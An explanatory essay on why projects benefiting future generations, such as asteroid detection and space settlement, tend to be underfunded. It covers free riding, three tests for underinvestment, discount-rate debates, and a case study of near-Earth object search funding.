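# Why long-term public goods are underfunded when future generations cannot vote: the case of space exploration

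## What the problem is and how to tell underinvestment from low spending

Some government projects will mainly benefit people who are not yet born. Many economists and philosophers worry that these projects get too little money because the people with the most to gain cannot vote or pay for them. One of the clearest examples in space exploration involves the asteroid Bennu, which is about 500 metres wide.

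In 2016 NASA launched the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft towards the asteroid Bennu. The Planetary Society's *Cost of OSIRIS-REx* puts the mission's lifetime cost at $1.02 billion, not adjusted for inflation. The craft spent more than two years close to Bennu, and its tracking data let researchers measure a very small force on the asteroid in detail. Sunlight warms Bennu's day side, the rock releases that heat after rotating into night, and the escaping heat pushes the asteroid with a force about equal to the weight of three grapes. Over a century, that push can determine whether Bennu goes through one of the narrow regions where Earth's gravity would set it on course for a later collision when it passes close to Earth in 2135. In 2021 NASA estimated the chance of an impact on 24 September 2182 at 1 in 2,700, and the chance of any impact up to 2300 at 1 in 1,750.

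An impact would be a disaster for the whole planet. In *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions*, Dai and Timmermann (2025) simulated strikes by Bennu-sized asteroids that put as much as 400 million tons of dust into the stratosphere. In the simulations, the world cooled by up to 4°C, precipitation decreased by 15 percent, and plant growth on land dropped by up to 36 percent.

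Almost everyone the warning could protect in 2182 has yet to be born, since a baby born in 2026 would be 156 by then. Taxpayers also got other things for their billion dollars, including a sample of Bennu's rock and dust that reached Earth in 2023, so only part of the money went toward helping people they will never meet.

### Public goods and people who cannot pay

Knowledge of Bennu's orbit is a public good, because no one can be excluded from its benefits and one person can enjoy them without leaving less for others. National defence is the textbook example. Food has neither feature, since a shop can refuse to hand it over and two people cannot eat the same grain of rice. Some goods have only one feature. Many people can watch the same film in a cinema, but the cinema can turn people away. A fishing ground may be open to everyone and still run out of fish.

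Public goods are hard to pay for, and a small example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* shows why. Suppose Bob and Sally would each give up to $100 to have a radio station, and the station costs $150. Building it is worthwhile, because what matters for a shared good is whether everyone's willingness to pay, added together, exceeds the cost:

r(Bob) + r(Sally) > c, or 100 + 100 > 150.

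If they split the bill, each comes out $25 ahead. But if Sally pays the whole bill, she loses $50 and Bob gets $100 worth of radio for nothing. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so the station never goes on air. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding. When the people involved are alive at the same time, a well-known solution is to tax Bob and Sally and build the station.

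An intergenerational public good is a public good that one generation pays for and that also, or mainly, benefits later ones. Sandler (2009), in *Intergenerational Public Goods*, treats such goods as assets that, once provided, keep benefiting later generations, often across national borders. The reference entry *Public goods* on the EA Forum, a site run by the effective altruism movement, uses protection from existential risk as its example. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A catastrophe that set humanity back ten thousand years would not count if people eventually rebuilt, and an impact by the asteroid Bennu very probably would not count either.

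A tax can rescue the radio station but not an intergenerational good, because the people of 2182 are outside the tax system and every other arrangement by which beneficiaries normally pay. *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* (Rangel 2003) describes three obstacles to charging later generations. Nobody can exclude them from the benefit once it exists, so nobody can charge them for access. They cannot sign a contract now to repay the cost. And they do not buy their way into society as people buy their way into a country club, where the price of membership can reflect the state of the golf course. By contrast, the owners of a listed company can sell their claim on future profits, so they gain today from an investment that will pay off after they are dead.

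Later generations also have no voice in the decision. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, point out that future people, unlike most groups, cannot defend their interests through politics or markets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes a permanent imbalance of power: people alive now can help or harm the people of 2182, who cannot help or harm them in return.

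Underfunding projects that benefit future generations is worse than ordinary free riding. In an ordinary free rider problem, everyone loses when nobody pays, so they have a reason to strike a deal. A generation that declines to track asteroids for the sake of people in the 2180s loses nothing by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes this point about climate change. Between nations, which persist through time, climate change is a free rider problem because every nation ends up worse off, but between individuals, who live and die, it is "worse than that" because the people who pass on the burden are no worse off for doing so.

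Generations overlap. A child who is five today will be old enough to vote in 2040 and may well be alive in 2100, and many people alive today will benefit from a project that pays off in thirty years. The difficulty grows the longer a project's benefits take to arrive.

### When the benefits of space spending arrive

A summary of William R. Lowry's book on public lands, on the bookseller Woodslane's site, lists "space programs" among the goods that governments provide for future generations, alongside balanced budgets and natural environments. That category is too broad, because most of the money in space pays for services that people use immediately. *Space, the Final Economic Frontier* (Weinzierl, 2018) reports that commercial satellite business brought in $246 billion of the sector's roughly $322 billion in revenue in 2015. Much of this business provides private goods in the economist's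 sense, because a broadcaster can scramble a signal and charge for access. Radio was once a public good because broadcasters could not exclude listeners, but digital technology made exclusion possible. Other satellite services, such as the navigation signals that any phone can pick up, remain public goods.

The search for near-Earth objects, asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's, is among the purest public goods in space. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 injured hundreds of people, and a warning of the next one would help people alive today. But a well-measured orbit also stays useful for a very long time. Monitoring systems usually look for impacts over the next 100 years, while *The Hazardous NEOs of the Future* (Fuentes-Muñoz, Farnocchia and colleagues, 2026) projects the orbits of about 36,600 known objects to the year 3000. For a large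 fraction of them, it rules out any crossing of Earth's orbit before then.

The benefits of scientific exploration tend to arrive unevenly over decades. Ideas are public goods unless a patent restricts their use, and Weinzierl counts basic science, national security and national pride among the public goods that NASA's founders wanted it to supply. At least one of these, national pride, comes as soon as a mission lands. A firm that hopes to mine an asteroid wants something it can own and sell, even if it relies on public science.

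A self-sustaining settlement, a community beyond Earth that could survive indefinitely without supplies from Earth, would take the longest to provide its public benefit. Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, has set out plans for a city of a million people on Mars within a century. Settlers would pay for private goods such as passage and housing. The public good would be protection for humanity's whole future, because the settlement could carry on after a catastrophe on Earth. It would provide none of that protection until it could manage without supply ships.

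| Spending | When most benefits arrive | Public part | Private part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and services | Now | Open navigation signals, defence | Broadcasting, broadband, images for sale |
| Asteroid search | Now and for decades, with some value for centuries | Nearly all of it | Very little |
| Science and exploration | Decades | Published knowledge, national pride | Patents, mining |
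| Self-sustaining settlement | A century or more | Insurance against existential risk | Passage, housing, local business |

### Three tests for underinvestment

NASA's budget fell from more than 0.7 percent of the US economy in the mid-1960s to around 0.1 percent five decades later, on Weinzierl's figures. A fall that large could reflect neglect, but it could equally reflect a country cutting spending after winning the race to the Moon. A project may deserve little money because it would achieve little, or because waiting twenty years would make it far cheaper. Whether a budget is too low depends on the standard used to judge it, and there are at least three reasonable standards.

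Under the own-interest test, a project is underfunded if more spending would be worth its cost to the people alive now. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis with later generations left out, and it can justify more spending than one might expect. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply it to a package of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume the package would cut by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that would save 181,500 lives on average.

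Shulman and Thornley then put those lives into dollars. US agencies value a life by adding up what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death until the reductions amount to one life. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit comes later than the cost, Shulman and Thornley apply a discount rate, which reduces the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed. At 7 percent a year over ten years, $646 billion remains. Americans already alive in 2025 would get about 80 percent of the years of life saved, so their share is about $517 billion, well above the cost.

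The least certain figure here is the 0.1-point cut in risk, which is a judgement about measures that no one has tried together. If the package cut the risk by less than about 0.08 points and the other figures stayed the same, its benefits to people alive now would no longer cover its cost. That margin is thin, but Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, and they chose a low value for a life and a high discount rate to make the test hard to pass.

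People also pay for things that do them no good at all. The interest-plus-altruism test takes the own-interest test and adds whatever people alive now would willingly pay for the sake of later generations. Shulman and Thornley bring it in for refuges, which are large shelters where a few survivors could sit out a catastrophe and then rebuild. A refuge would save hardly anyone now living, so it does badly on self-interest. But if Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. (The $5 is an illustration. Whether people would really pay it is a question for surveys.)

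Some economists leave altruism out of such calculations because they argue that anyone who cares about a stranger's gains should care equally about the stranger's share of the cost, and the two cancel out. Shulman and Thornley answer that future people do not share the cost. That seems right as long as the present generation actually pays, but a government that borrows to build a refuge passes some of the cost on to future people.

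Under the all-generations test, a project is underfunded if more spending would be worth its cost when everyone's wellbeing counts equally, whenever they live. This standard is justified partly by fairness, since a person's date of birth looks like a poor reason to count their suffering for less. Its results depend largely on how many people will live in the future. Barrett and Schmidt cite a fairly conservative estimate of 10¹⁴ people still to come, or about 10,000 for everyone alive today. With that many future people, even a tiny cut in existential risk can outweigh enormous present costs, so Shulman and Thornley think no democracy could sustain a policy built on this reasoning. They imagine governments cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies deep underground.

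The all-generations test is easier to defend for asteroids than for Mars because the benefits differ in kind. People will almost certainly be living on Earth in 2182, and sparing them an asteroid impact would clearly benefit them. The main benefit of a Mars settlement is that humanity would survive a catastrophe that would otherwise have ended it. Some philosophers deny that anyone loses if future people never exist, and they could give equal weight to everyone who *will* live while seeing much less value in the settlement.

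A hypothetical project shows how much the tests' results can differ. A country is deciding how many telescopes to build for its asteroid search. Each costs $100 million and finds fewer new asteroids than the one before it. All figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Telescope | Cost | Worth to people alive now | Extra they would pay for later generations | Worth to later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
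| First | 100 | 140 | 30 | 600 |
| Second | 100 | 80 | 30 | 400 |
| Third | 100 | 40 | 20 | 200 |
| Fourth | 100 | 10 | 10 | 60 |

On the own-interest test the country should build one telescope, because the second would bring living people only $80 million. Add altruism and the second is worth $110 million to them, so the answer is two. On the all-generations test the third is worth $240 million and the fourth only $70 million, so the answer is three. (The altruism column drops out of that last sum, since later people's gains now count directly and adding it would count them twice.)

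Suppose the country already has two telescopes. A campaigner and a finance minister could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the search is underfunded, because the campaigner counts the benefits to everyone, including future generations, while the minister counts only the benefits to voters. They would disagree about building a third telescope, but both would oppose a fourth.

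Settling such a quarrel means valuing the benefits, testing the project, identifying the cause and choosing a remedy, in that order. Valuing the benefits is hard when they arrive after the payers have died. The test result then narrows the search for a cause. If a project passes the own-interest test and still goes unfunded, indifference to the future is a poor explanation, and it makes more sense to look at causes such as countries free riding on one another. If it passes only the all-generations test, voters who refuse to pay may understand their own interests well, in which case telling them more about asteroids will not change their minds.

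## Valuing benefits that arrive after the payers have died

In the telescope example, the first telescope was worth $600 million to later generations. A real government would have to work such a figure out. Most governments estimate the benefit in the year it arrives, in dollars with inflation removed, and then apply a discount rate:

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

Here B is the benefit, t is the number of years until it arrives, and r is the discount rate. PV is the present value, the most that the benefit would justify spending today. Because the discount compounds, a small difference in r changes PV greatly over a century. The table applies the formula to a benefit of $1 billion that arrives in 100 years and to one that arrives in 156 years, when the asteroid Bennu's chance of hitting Earth is highest.

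| Discount rate | $1 billion in 100 years | $1 billion in 2182 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $370 million | $212 million |
| 2 percent | $138 million | $46 million |
| 3 percent | $52 million | $10 million |
| 5 percent | $7.6 million | $500,000 |
| 7 percent | $1.2 million | $26,000 |

A government that uses a discount rate of 1 percent would pay about 300 times as much for the benefit in 100 years as a government that uses 7 percent, even if the two agreed completely about the asteroid, the telescope and the damage. The amount a government would pay therefore depends heavily on where its rate comes from.

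### The Ramsey formula

Economists often build the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save:

r = δ + μg

The first term, δ (delta), is pure time preference, the part of the rate that discounts wellbeing only because it comes later. The growth rate, g, is the percentage by which consumption per person rises each year. μ (mu) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich if μ is 1, and a quarter as much if μ is 2.

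The formula combines two reductions in the value of a future dollar. After t years of growth, people are about e^(gt) times richer, so an extra dollar brings them only e^(−μgt) times as much wellbeing as it would bring someone today. Pure time preference then multiplies the value of that wellbeing by e^(−δt). Multiplying the two factors gives e^(−(δ + μg)t), which is the same as discounting the dollar at a yearly rate of δ + μg.

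HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives a discount rate of 3.5 percent, which the British government used until October 2026. The rate was the sum of 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe, and 2 percent for growth multiplied by a μ of 1.

### Later people will probably be richer

If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, people a century from now will consume about seven times as much as people today. With a μ of 1, this growth reduces the present value of the $1 billion to $138 million, even if pure time preference is zero.

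This reason for discounting is about wealth, and timing matters only because later people are likely to be richer. The same reasoning favours giving a dollar to a poor person over a rich person living at the same time. This part of the discount would disappear if growth stopped, and it would reverse if later people were poorer than us, making a dollar for them count for more than a dollar now.

Growth forecasts therefore matter a lot. The British Treasury's 2 percent growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999, as Freeman and Groom (2026) point out in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the Treasury commissioned. They recommend 1.5 percent, and many of the people they surveyed expect growth to fall to 1 percent over the next century. They also recommend raising μ to 1.25, which pushes the discount rate back up.

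The wealth argument works for money but much less well for lives. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person, but a rich person's death is not necessarily less bad. The British government has therefore discounted health benefits at only 1.5 percent, a rate that leaves out growth. Freeman and Groom would reach nearly the same result by converting health into money, raising its value by about 2 percent a year as people get richer, and then discounting it at the same rate as other benefits. Over 100 years, a benefit keeps 23 percent of its value at a flat 1.5 percent and 3 percent at a flat 3.5 percent. An analyst who valued the lives saved by an asteroid search at today's prices and then discounted them at the full 3.5 percent would undervalue them about sevenfold.

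### Whether a later person's wellbeing counts for less

Many people would rather have a smaller benefit now than a larger one later in their own lives. Gottlieb (2022), in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, gives the example of a radio contest whose winner can have a skiing weekend in Vermont now or a lavish week in the Alps in five years. Someone who chooses Vermont may be foolish, but they bear the loss themselves. Discounting between generations is different because one person gets the benefit and someone else goes without. If pure time preference is 5 percent a year, a death in 75 years matters 2.58 percent as much as a death today.

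The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a positive rate of pure time preference leads to absurd conclusions. In their example, which Gottlieb retells, a person's death from cancer at 25 could be justified because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert. Cleopatra lived about 2,050 years ago, so at a rate of 1 percent a year, one unit of her wellbeing would outweigh more than 700 million units of ours. At the British figure of 0.5 percent, it would outweigh about 28,000.

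Most moral philosophers agree with Cowen and Parfit that pure time preference should be zero. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that they may have overlooked agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting. A parent has a reason to feed their own child first, even though other children matter just as much. People alive today might have a similar reason to put their contemporaries, and then their children's generation, ahead of strangers in the distant future. The Cleopatra example only partly counts against this view. We have no special tie to Cleopatra, so we needn't think that her dessert outweighs a life today. But the view would have allowed her own generation to think so, which is still hard to accept.

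One objection Parfit had already raised to this kind of argument is that special concern gives no reason to discount grave harms. A parent may buy presents for their own child and not the neighbour's, but may not poison the neighbour's child to pay for the presents. The harms in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* include accidental deaths from escaped radiation, which the present generation would have caused. The objection seems weaker for asteroids, because a generation that doesn't look for them fails to prevent a harm rather than causing one, and people usually have more freedom to favour their own when deciding whom to rescue.

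Parfit's other objection is to the constant rate. People may well care less about their great-grandchildren than about their children, but a constant rate would keep shrinking the weight given to descendants by the same percentage every year, until a million deaths counted for less than a headache. If special concern for descendants supports discounting at all, it seems to support a discount that levels off.

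Other economists try to avoid the ethical question by inferring the discount rate from market behaviour. The best-known is William Nordhaus, who in 2007 used pure time preference of 1.5 percent and a μ of 2 in his model of climate change, so that the model's returns on investment would match those in real markets. With growth of about 2 percent, these values give a discount rate of 5.5 percent. A strong argument for this approach is that the money could be invested instead. Suppose a project costs $50 million and brings later people $1 billion in a century. If investments earn 5 percent, putting the same $50 million in a fund would leave them about $6.6 billion, so they would be better off with the fund.

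That argument doesn't require anyone to think that later people matter less. It does require the fund to exist, and every government for a hundred years to leave it alone. If the real alternative to a telescope is a tax cut that people spend this year, the fund's return is beside the point. There are also doubts about market rates themselves. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, argued in a submission to the British review that failures such as climate change and the loss of nature bias them. They also come from the choices of people alive now, mostly about their own money. (Surveys find that many people would trade dozens of lives in a century for one today, but a widespread preference can still be unfair.)

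Nicholas Stern took the opposite approach in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. He saw no good reason to count later wellbeing for less, except that nobody may be alive to enjoy it. He therefore set δ at 0.1 percent a year, which implies about a 10 percent chance that humanity will not survive the next century. This is a discount for risk, although it appears in the same place in the formula as pure time preference. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends such discounting against Parfit and concludes that it will usually produce lower rates than those inferred from people's behaviour.

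Stern discounts future benefits at 1.4 percent a year. He multiplies expected consumption growth of 1.3 percent by a μ of 1, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and adds 0.1 percent for time preference. At this rate, a $1 billion benefit that arrives in 100 years is worth about $249 million today, compared with about $4.7 million at Nordhaus's rate of roughly 5.5 percent.

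Choosing a test for underinvestment resolves some of this disagreement. Market rates suit the own-interest test fairly well, because the people who benefit also set those rates through their saving and borrowing. The interest-plus-altruism test needs no separate rate for later people's gains, because living people's willingness to pay already determines the value of those gains. The all-generations test rules out pure time preference by definition, but it still permits Stern's allowance and discounting on the grounds that later people may be richer.

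### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody knows how fast economies will grow over the next century, so an analyst may honestly be unsure whether the right rate is 1 percent or 7 percent. If the two are equally likely, it seems natural to use 4 percent, which makes the $1 billion worth about $20 million. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this is a mistake. The analyst should average the present values instead of the rates:

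½ × $370 million + ½ × $1.2 million ≈ $185 million

A single rate of about 1.7 percent would give the same answer. If 7 percent is right, the benefit is worth almost nothing, so nearly all of the average comes from the possibility that 1 percent is right. This effect strengthens with time, so the effective rate falls from 3.9 percent for a benefit next year to 3.5 percent for one in ten years, 2.3 percent for one in fifty and 1.4 percent for one in two hundred. Economists call this pattern a declining discount rate.

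The result depends on the uncertainty being lasting. If a new coin toss chose between 1 and 7 percent every year, good and bad years would largely cancel out, and the effective rate would stay near 3.9 percent forever. Freeman and Groom studied British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that its ordinary ups and downs were too small and brief to justify much of a decline in the rate. They found a larger decline only when they allowed for the possibility that the economy could settle into a long period of slower growth. They then estimate that the rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years and change little after that.

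The economist Christian Gollier found a puzzle in Weitzman's argument. Suppose the government puts the $185 million in a fund, with equal chances that it earns 1 percent or 7 percent a year for a century. On average the fund would grow to about $81 billion, which makes a project that yields $1 billion look much worse than the fund. Almost all of that average comes from the 7 percent case, so the same uncertainty now seems to favour a high rate. Gollier and Weitzman proposed a solution together in 2010. If the fund did grow that large, the people who inherited it would live in a very rich world, where each extra dollar does little good. When the calculation includes this, the two methods agree, and the rate for the distant future falls towards the lowest possible one.

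### The official rates

The United States changed its discounting rules in 2023 and later reversed the change. In a 2003 circular, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, told agencies to assess regulations at both 3 percent and 7 percent. The lower rate represented how people trade present against future consumption, and the higher one represented returns on private investment. In November 2023 OMB replaced both with a default of 2 percent, up from 1.7 percent in its April draft (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). OMB based the rate for the first 30 years on the average yield of ten-year Treasury securities from 1993 to 2022 (*Circular A-4 Appendix*, 2023). Cordes, one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, supported a revision with some caveats (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

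In January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the new circular and reinstated the old one, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. Agencies therefore again use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent for regulations. If a rule has important effects on later generations, they may add a calculation at a lower positive rate.

OMB has a separate circular, A-94, for spending projects such as telescopes. OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023) based its risk-free rate on the average real return on long-term government debt over 30 years. The rates OMB (2026) issued in March 2026 are for narrower questions, such as whether to lease or buy a building, and OMB excludes their use in cost-benefit analysis of public investment. NASA could use them to find the cheaper of two ways to build a telescope, but not to decide whether the telescope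 is worth building.

Britain has used declining discount rates since 2003. According to HM Treasury, the rate was 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent after that. Since 2018 the calculation has also stopped at 125 years. Bennu's most likely impact date, in 2182, is 156 years away, so that rule would have excluded the damage avoided then.

According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), the Treasury asked for a new review in December 2025 partly because it worried that a discount rate of 3.5 percent undervalued the distant benefits of very large projects. Freeman and Groom start with pure time preference of 0.5 percent, add 1.25 × 1.5 percent for growth, and subtract 0.5 percent because the possibility of rare economic disasters makes saving more valuable. The result is 1.875 percent, which they round up to 2 percent after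 comparing it with British government bond yields and other evidence. They then add 1 percent, for a total of 3 percent, because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well, which makes them less useful as protection against bad times.

The Treasury announced in September that it would lower the rate (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). On 28 October 2026, it updated *The Green Book* (2013), its guide to judging spending proposals. The headline rate is now 3 percent, and the government will review it every five years. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

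The table shows the present value of $1 billion received in 100 years under each set of rates. The last two rows use the rates Freeman and Groom recommend, of which the government has adopted only the 3 percent headline rate for the first 30 years.

| Rates | Years 1–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–100 | $1 billion is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regulations, higher rate | 7% | 7% | 7% | $1.2 million |
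| US regulations, lower rate | 3% | 3% | 3% | $52 million |
| UK until October 2026 | 3.5% | 3% | 2.5% | $51 million |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects | 3% | 2.5% | 2.25% | $78 million |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | 1.5% | 1% | 0.75% | $339 million |

"Social insurance" here means projects that pay off most when society is in serious trouble, such as preparing for pandemics. An extra pound does more good when people have lost a lot, so Freeman and Groom recommend a lower discount rate for these projects, provided the Treasury approves each exception. Asteroid defence seems to qualify for the same reason. If it does, a benefit a century from now would be worth over four times as much as under the standard rates.

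### Why extinction fits the method badly

Discounting works best for projects that make people slightly richer or poorer while the rest of the world carries on as expected. *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change* describes how economists compare different kinds of effects by converting them into changes in consumption. That is reasonable for a bridge, but harder to justify even for the impact of an asteroid the size of Bennu. If plant growth on land dropped by a third, survivors might be poorer than people today, and the usual discount for growth would lower the value of benefits to them when it should raise it.

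The formula becomes less reliable as disasters become more extreme. With a μ of 1.25, an extra dollar gets 2.4 times as much weight when a person's income halves and about 316 times as much when it falls to a hundredth of its earlier level. The weight rises without limit as income approaches zero. If nobody survives, the formula can't be applied because there is no income to put into it.

Stern's allowance for extinction can also mislead when a project reduces the risk of extinction. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year, and that population and wellbeing otherwise stay constant. Humanity would then last another 1,000 years on average (1 ÷ 0.001). A project that permanently cut the risk to 0.09 percent would raise the average to about 1,111 years, a gain of 111 years of everyone's wellbeing. An analyst who kept 0.1 percent in the discount rate would miss this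 gain completely, because it comes entirely from lowering that figure.

Even with this mistake corrected, the answer remains very sensitive to pure time preference. Adding the 0.5 percent that Freeman and Groom recommend, which looks harmless when appraising a road, cuts the value of making humanity safer by more than 97 percent, from 111 years to about three.

A related flaw in the old British rate was that its extra 1 percent for catastrophe combined existential risk, the risk of individual death and the risk that a project would become obsolete, with no breakdown between them. If all of it had been existential risk, it would have implied a 63 percent chance of human extinction within a century. Freeman and Groom keep the 1 percent only as an adjustment for projects that do best when the economy is strong.

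They would drop standard discount rates for benefits more than 125 years away, because small errors in the rate grow too large. Over 500 years, discounting at 2.25 percent instead of 2 percent cuts a benefit's present value by about 70 percent. For irreversible outcomes such as extinction, they prefer a real options approach, which puts a value on keeping a choice open until people know more. The IFoA, Britain's professional body for actuaries, similarly asks in *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026) whether tools designed for gradual changes are suitable for decisions that could transform society.

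For very distant benefits, Freeman and Groom recommend an explicit welfare analysis. To do this, an analyst could describe the main ways the future might go, estimate how likely each is with and without the project, and compare how well people would live in each. For a settlement on Mars, the analyst would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe on Earth and the chance that the settlement would survive it. The analyst would also have to decide how much it matters that the settlers' descendants get to exist, which cannot be settled by choosing a discount rate.

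## Testing a case: the search for dangerous asteroids

The search for near-Earth objects suits the three tests because astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit Earth and how many they have yet to find. Estimates of the death toll are the least reliable, since no large asteroid has struck a populated area in modern times.

### How often asteroids hit and how many remain unfound

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated 5 million near-Earth objects at least about 140 metres wide and followed each one for 150 years. Three hit Earth. That is a chance of 4 in a billion per object per year, or 9 impacts every 100,000 years for the about 22,800 real objects of that size. Three hits are very few to base a rate on, and a fourth would have raised the estimate to 12. Two other recent estimates are 4 per 100,000 years,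 close to an estimate from 1958. Such impacts seem to happen about once every 11,000 to 25,000 years.

Larger asteroids hit less often. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) cites an estimate of about 3,000 objects wider than 420 metres, each with a 1.66-in-a-billion chance of hitting Earth in a given year. At that rate, one of them would hit about once every 200,000 years. *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad, 2021) uses a rate of one impact every 600,000 years for objects wider than a kilometre.

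Astronomers knew of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids at the start of December 2026, according to the European Space Agency NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). The total is a poor measure of safety because most of these asteroids are small. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 asteroids over a kilometre wide, with about 50 left to find, and 11,373 over 140 metres, with about 14,000 left. Astronomers had therefore found roughly 95 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (Hadjara, Pomazan and colleagues, 2026) gives similar shares, and only about 10 percent for objects between 45 and 140 metres.

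These percentages are estimates, because astronomers have to infer how many objects they haven't seen. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) cites lower figures of 88 percent for kilometre-sized objects and 38 percent for those over 140 metres. Progress is also slow. Telescopes found 2,698 new objects in the first eleven months of 2026, a few hundred behind the previous year's pace, and the *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre notes that small objects increasingly dominate the new finds.

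Estimating expected deaths takes more guesswork. In 1908 an object 50 to 80 metres wide exploded over Tunguska in Siberia and flattened more than 2,000 square kilometres of forest. Earth has about 16 people per square kilometre, counting the oceans as well as land, so an area that size holds about 32,000 people on average. If a third of them died, the toll would be about 10,000. The flattened area grows roughly with the square of the asteroid's width, and the same reasoning gives an average of about 200,000 deaths for objects between 140 metres and a kilometre wide.

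That figure covers only the blast. About one in eight of these objects is wider than 420 metres, which is close to Bennu's size, and an impact that large could ruin harvests around the world. If the resulting famine killed 40 million people, the average death toll for the whole class would rise to about 5 million. For objects over a kilometre, the table uses a death toll of a tenth of humanity.

| Width | Time between impacts | Share found | Average deaths a year with no search | Average deaths a year from objects still unfound |
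|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–140 m | 100–1,000 years | 10% | 10–100 | 9–90 |
| 140 m–1 km | 11,000–25,000 years | 45% | 8–450 | 4–250 |
| Over 1 km | 600,000 years | 95% | 1,400 | 70 |

Nugent and colleagues warn that averages of this kind make a rare catastrophe look like a small regular loss. In almost every year, asteroids kill no one. A cost-benefit analysis still needs the averages, and these show how much the danger from the largest asteroids has shrunk as astronomers have found them and ruled out collisions in the near future.

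### What a warning is worth

Finding a dangerous asteroid saves lives only if someone can then deflect it or move people out of its way. NASA tested deflection in 2022 by crashing the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a moon about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid. Nugent and colleagues report that the crash changed the moon's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second and shortened its orbit by 33 minutes, at a cost of $324.5 million.

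A change that small can be enough if it comes early. Speeding up or slowing down an asteroid changes how long it takes to orbit the Sun, so it drifts further from its original course with each orbit. The drift is about three times the speed change multiplied by the time elapsed. A push like DART's would therefore move an asteroid about 2,500 kilometres in ten years and about 6,200 in twenty-five, which is close to Earth's radius. Bennu has roughly 37 times the volume of Dimorphos, so deflecting it would take a much heavier spacecraft, several spacecraft, or far more time.

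DART was a test, and nobody has a second spacecraft ready. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that humanity has no way to deflect the asteroids it hasn't tracked. Engineers are also still learning how asteroids respond to an impact. ESA's Hera spacecraft reached Dimorphos in November 2026, and its first images showed a crater as wide as Dimorphos, with other areas apparently untouched.

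The asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres wide, tested the warning system. According to *Startvorbereitung von NEO Surveyor* (2025), a German site's collection of press reports, its estimated chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 reached 3.1 percent on 18 February 2025 and fell to 0.36 percent within three days. Further observations then ruled out an impact. Such a rise and fall is normal. While an orbit is uncertain, Earth covers only a small part of the region the asteroid might pass through. New measurements shrink that region, so Earth covers more of it and the estimate rises, until the region no longer includes Earth.

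If 2024 YR4 had really been on course to hit Earth, nearly eight years would have been ample time to evacuate a city and perhaps enough to attempt a deflection. But astronomers discovered the asteroid two days after it had passed closest to Earth, so on a different path it could have hit without warning.

### Three decades of funding

In the 1990s the US Congress began funding the Spaceguard survey, a group of projects that looked for asteroids more than a kilometre wide. The survey cost about $70 million, according to Thorstad, and has led to the mapping of about 95 percent of these asteroids.

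In 2005, Congress set a harder target in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which required NASA to find 90 percent of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. Six years after the deadline, NASA is about halfway there. Bruce Betts, chief scientist of The Planetary Society, told ABC News in *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026) that the main reason was a lack of sufficiently sensitive telescopes. That lack had a financial cause, since Congress had set the target without providing money for a new space telescope to meet it.

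From 2006, astronomers entered an infrared telescope called NEOCam in NASA's competitions for planetary science missions. It had to compete with spacecraft designed for scientific discovery, and NASA chose others. In 2019 the agency took it up as a planetary defence mission under the name NEO Surveyor. NASA expected it to cost $500–600 million and to launch as early as 2025.

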